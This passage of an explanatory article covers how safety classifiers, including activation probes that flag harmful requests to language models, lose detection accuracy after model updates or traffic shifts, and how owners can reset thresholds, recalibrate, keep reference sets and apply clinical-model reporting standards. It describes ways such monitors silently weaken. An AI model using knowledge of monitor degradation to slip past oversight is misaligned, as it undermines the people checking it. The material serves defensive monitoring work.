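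An owner should still check AUC, because updates can damage the ranking too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. AUC fell by a median of 0.037, and by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found AUC losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 after training a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests. Both studies found much less harm from quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs, the median loss was only about 0.009. The studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and nobody has worked out which of these differences explains the gap.

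### Resetting the threshold

If the ranking is intact, a new threshold restores the old false-positive rate. In the normal-score example, the new threshold is 2.33 + 1.3 = 3.63, which again flags 1% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones. The owner can find this threshold without knowing the size of the shift, by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing the score that 1% of them reach. The owner needs the prompts because their old scores no longer apply, but doesn't need new labels.

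Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts, and the false-positive rate, averaged over many repetitions, returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cells. After a single reset, the rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so the owner might easily end up with 0.7% or 1.3%.

Resetting the threshold can also reveal a drop in detection that barely affects AUC. After the Mistral update, the probe's AUC on the second collection of prompts fell by only 0.004. But once the threshold was reset to restore a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 62.6% of harmful prompts, down from 71.3% before the update. AUC changed little because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while this probe operates at one end of the range.

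The stored prompts have to resemble current harmless traffic. Suppose their scores follow the standard normal distribution, but a tenth of today's harmless requests are security questions whose scores centre on 1.5. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the stored prompts and 20% of the security questions, so the actual false-positive rate is 2.9%. Shire and Kim cite another study in which resetting the threshold restored the rate only when the harmless prompts came from the population on which the owner had originally validated it.

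Live traffic is current, so an owner might prefer to adjust the threshold until the probe flags the same share of unlabelled requests as before the update. This worked when 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, because the extra harmful prompts had pushed the threshold up.

Some owners apply many rules to one score, such as blocking at one level and alerting a reviewer at another. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes converting each release's scores to a fixed scale, so that the rules can stay the same. On this scale, 0.3 always means that 1% of harmless cases score at least that high, and 0.5 means that 0.1% do. On card payments that Berlin had not used to fit the scale, the 1% level flagged 1.02% of honest transactions. The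 test used a single fraud detector, so it doesn't show how well the scale holds when a model is retrained.

### Keeping a fixed reference set

Operators should therefore keep a fixed set of labelled cases and rescore it after every change to the classifier or to anything it depends on, including changes made by a supplier. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, for example, says that the company plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service, and that customers may need to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores.

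The set should include hard negatives, with their results reported separately. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by only 17% on Shire and Kim's main test prompts but more than doubled on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The set also needs harmful cases from each important category, because a detector could stop catching one kind of harm while its scores for harmless requests stay the same.

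Measuring a low false-positive rate requires many harmless cases. By Berlin's rule of thumb, measuring a rate p to within a fraction r of its value takes about 4/(r²p) of them. A 1% rate therefore requires about 6,400 cases to get within 25% of the true value, or 1,600 to get within 50%. A 0.1% rate requires ten times as many.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran such a set of 117,709 Norwegian mammograms through two versions of a commercial system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The share of cancers with the top score rose from 78% to 83%, and the share of examinations without cancer that got it rose from 9.6% to 10.1%. A clinic that recalls every woman with the top score could therefore work out the extra recalls before it installs the new version.

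The owner can't detect changes in traffic with a fixed set, so they also need fresh cases. Suppose an update raises the false-positive rate on the fixed set from 1% to 2%, and reviewers find that the updated detector flags 5% of current harmless requests. If the old version is still available and flags 3% of those same requests, the traffic had already become harder before the update, and restoring the old version would remove only two of the four extra percentage points.

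## What should be done once the cause is known?

The right repair depends on the cause, which the classifier's owner usually finds by ruling out other possible causes. The order of the checks matters because a problem missed early can make later results meaningless.

### The order of the checks

The order below follows from what each method costs and assumes. It is not an established protocol.

1. Check that the drop is larger than sampling error, because otherwise there may be nothing to explain. A detection rate near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points if the sample contains 100 positives, and about 1.4 points if it contains 1,000. The earlier test result has its own error too. For a fall from 75% to 70%, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points with 100 positives in each sample and 2.0 points with 1,000 in each.
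2. Check the data pipeline and the model version. Rescoring a stored reference set is cheap, and every later check assumes that the scores came from the intended classifier working on intact inputs. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, gives missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types as examples of faults to look for.
3. Relabel cases from both periods under one policy, including a random sample of unflagged cases. The remaining checks compare labels across periods, so a change of policy would distort them all.
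4. Compare the case mix, including the share of positives. Binuya and colleagues report that methodologists recommend this as a first step in testing a model on new data. It shows whether the samples overlap enough for weighting and whether the benchmark may need a correction for prevalence.
5. Calculate the model-based benchmark or the weighted comparison. The benchmark needs accurate probabilities and the weights need overlap, so the previous steps help the owner choose. If both are possible but disagree, the owner should recheck the probabilities and the features used for matching.
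6. Look within groups, even if the overall model failure is close to zero, because a failure in a small group barely changes the total.
7. Refit the classifier on some of the new labels and test it on the rest. This comes last because it usually needs the most labels, and because refitting on wrong labels or broken inputs would build the fault into the new version. Debray and colleagues cite similar advice for clinical models, which is to measure performance in the new data before updating anything.

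If a weak detector is letting dangerous requests through, its owner can lower the threshold or send more requests to reviewers without waiting for the checks to finish. The owner should record the date of the change, so that nobody later mistakes its effects for a new shift.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | What it needs | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores have moved but kept their order | New threshold | Current harmless cases, scored by the current version | Poor ranking |
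| All predicted risks are too high or too low | Corrected intercept | Labels to estimate one number | Poor ranking |
| Predictions are too extreme or too cautious | Corrected intercept and slope | Labels to estimate two numbers | Poor ranking |
| Inputs have different relative effects | Re-estimated coefficients | Labels to estimate a number for every input | Missing information |
| Unfamiliar kinds of case have arrived | New training data | Labelled examples of those kinds | Missing information |
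| Positives and negatives look alike on the current inputs | New features | New measurements and a new validation | Cases that still look alike |
| Cases are harder and no better information exists | Revised claim about the classifier | Separate results for each kind of case | The performance itself |

Correcting the intercept adds the same number to every patient's predicted log-odds. For example, in the first test of the thrombosis model, the actual odds of a clot were 0.59 times the predicted odds. Adding log(0.59), or −0.53, turns a predicted risk of 30% into 20%. The patients' risks stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Binuya and colleagues note that some methodologists consider poor discrimination worse than poor calibration because recalibration can fix only poor calibration.

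*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows how the clinical remedies differ for a model that predicts a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF. Correcting the intercept alone hardly changed it, from −0.995 to −0.983. Correcting the slope as well multiplied every coefficient by about 0.74, because the predictions had been too extreme. Re-estimating the coefficients also changed their relative sizes, which a single slope correction cannot do. The coefficient for injecting sperm directly into the egg, compared with standard IVF, fell from 0.216 to −0.006, and the one for male infertility rose from −0.101 to 0.051.

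Vergouwe and colleagues also developed a closed testing procedure for choosing between these remedies. It first checks whether a fully refitted model fits significantly better than the original, and keeps the original if not. If the refitted model does fit better, the procedure tests whether a new intercept would be enough, and then a new intercept and slope. It chooses the refitted model only if neither is enough. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the procedure to outcomes with more than two categories.

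Simple corrections often work as well as complex ones. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, regular updating worked better than never updating, whichever method was used. Closed testing and routine refitting never did better than recalibration, and they often needed substantially more data to do as well. The difference in data could be much larger for a detector, because refitting a probe that reads 4,096 activations means re-estimating 4,097 coefficients, while recalibrating its score means estimating only two.

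Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating deep neural networks. An owner can still recalibrate a network's output score, but there is less evidence on when retraining is worthwhile or how much data it needs.

They also found no warnings about updating a model when doctors give very effective treatment to the patients it marks as high-risk. In the earlier blood-pressure example, recalibrating on the outcomes of treated patients would lower their predicted risk from 80% to 40%. A hospital that treats patients with a predicted risk above 50% would then stop giving them a treatment that works.

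Adding new features can separate cases that reweighting or retraining could not, as when Ray gave language models the source of an instruction. But *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* likens adding predictors to developing a new model, which then needs its own external validation.

If nothing can separate the cases better, the owner should change what they claim about the classifier. The FDA notes that poor performance in a subgroup can make a device unsafe for that group, which can limit the population the device is intended for. The company in the invented audit could publish both detection rates, 95% for openly harmful requests and 35% for requests close to legitimate work, and rely on other safeguards for the second kind.

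### A drop is still a drop

The main objection to this analysis is that a drop explained by case mix matters just as much to the people who depend on the classifier as any other drop. Suppose the company in the audit repairs all of the model failure. Its detector would still catch only 75.5% of harmful requests on current traffic, compared with 87.5% in testing. Of every 1,000 harmful requests, 245 would get through instead of 125, and calling the detector "valid" doesn't help the victims of the additional 120. A company could even use the diagnosis as an excuse to do nothing.

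Knowing the cause of a drop helps identify which remedy could work, but it doesn't establish whether the performance is acceptable. If case mix explains the whole drop, retraining on the same features will probably achieve little, and the owner may need new features, a second safeguard or a narrower use. Whether to keep using the classifier depends on the consequences of its decisions, not on reaching a particular AUC. Binuya and colleagues point out that a model can rank patients well, give accurate probabilities and still be useless to doctors.

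### Net benefit

Net benefit measures whether acting on a classifier's predictions does more good than harm. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children*, a study that applies it, gives this formula:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of cases, and pₜ is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which acting seems worthwhile. A doctor who treats patients with a risk of 20% or more accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of a true positive.

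Researchers compare the model's net benefit with that of treating nobody, which is zero, and that of treating everybody. In the five-group example, with ten patients per group, a valid model can fail to beat treating everybody once the 0.1 and 0.9 groups are removed.

| | Development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 20%: use the model | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| Threshold 20%: treat everybody | 0.375 | 0.375 |
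| Threshold 40%: use the model | 0.300 | 0.222 |
| Threshold 40%: treat everybody | 0.167 | 0.167 |

At the 20% threshold in development, using the model leaves the ten lowest-risk patients untreated. This avoids nine unnecessary treatments, worth 2.25 true positives, and misses one patient who needed treatment. The gain over treating everybody is 1.25 true positives among 50 patients, or 0.025 per patient. In deployment, nobody has a risk below 30%, so using the model at the 20% threshold means treating everybody. A doctor could do that without a model, so it isn't worth using at that threshold. It is still useful at the 40% threshold.

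A model with wrong probabilities can do worse than the better of two simple policies, acting on every case or acting on none. Correcting the probabilities removes this risk, apart from the cost of running the model. This helps explain why updating reduced the risk of harm from the heart models that Gulati and colleagues tested.

The same calculation works for detectors, such as the one described at the start, which has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the owner would accept nine wrongly blocked requests to stop one harmful one, the threshold probability is 10%. When 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful, blocking has a net benefit equivalent to stopping 900 − 990/9 = 790 harmful requests. When only 0.1% are harmful, the net benefit is 90 − 999/9 = −21, so blocking does more harm than good by the owner's standard. A higher score threshold might make blocking worthwhile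 again.

Somebody has to choose how many wrongly blocked requests to accept for each harmful one stopped, and people may reasonably disagree. A potential victim might accept 99, and by that standard the detector's net benefit is still about 80. The owner loses customers when the detector wrongly blocks them, while other people may suffer from what it misses, so the owner's preferred threshold shouldn't automatically be the one used. Researchers often plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds, so that readers can apply their own. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends publishing this curve with the AUC, a calibration plot and the distribution of predicted probabilities for each outcome.

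### Guidance on reporting and monitoring

The 2024 *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, covers much of the information needed for a diagnosis. Researchers who test an existing model should:

- identify differences in setting, entry criteria, outcome and predictors between the development and test data
- compare the distributions of important predictors and of the outcome
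- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups
- describe any updating and how the updated model performed

The checklist doesn't include a model-based AUC or a breakdown of the performance drop into case mix and model failure. It sets minimum standards for published studies, so it doesn't require hospitals to keep monitoring a model.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices plan how to detect changes in performance and watch for possible causes, including changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data and users' behaviour. It doesn't recommend estimating how much each cause contributed. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, the route for devices similar to one already on the market, but it can make a plan a condition of approval for some other devices. *FDA to prioritize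 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that finalising this guidance was among the agency's priorities for the next 12 months.

The FDA is still gathering views on what should happen after a drop. In its nonbinding *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it asked manufacturers and hospitals what triggers a closer evaluation and how they define and respond to worse performance. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, also nonbinding, on medical devices that use generative AI. The possible approaches include repeating benchmark tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of a device's output, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes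 to the underlying model, the same problem the owner of a probe faces.

The FDA has issued final guidance on planned updates. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a manufacturer can have a plan for specified changes authorised in advance, then make those changes without a new application for each one. Such a plan could cover regular recalibration.

None of these documents applies to a detector of harmful requests to an AI system. A partial counterpart is the accuracy reporting that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms, but an accuracy figure doesn't show why performance changed. Other laws may require more. The detector's owner could follow the TRIPOD+AI items voluntarily by publishing the mix of cases in each sample, the error rates for each kind of case with confidence intervals, and any changes to the threshold or the labelling policy.
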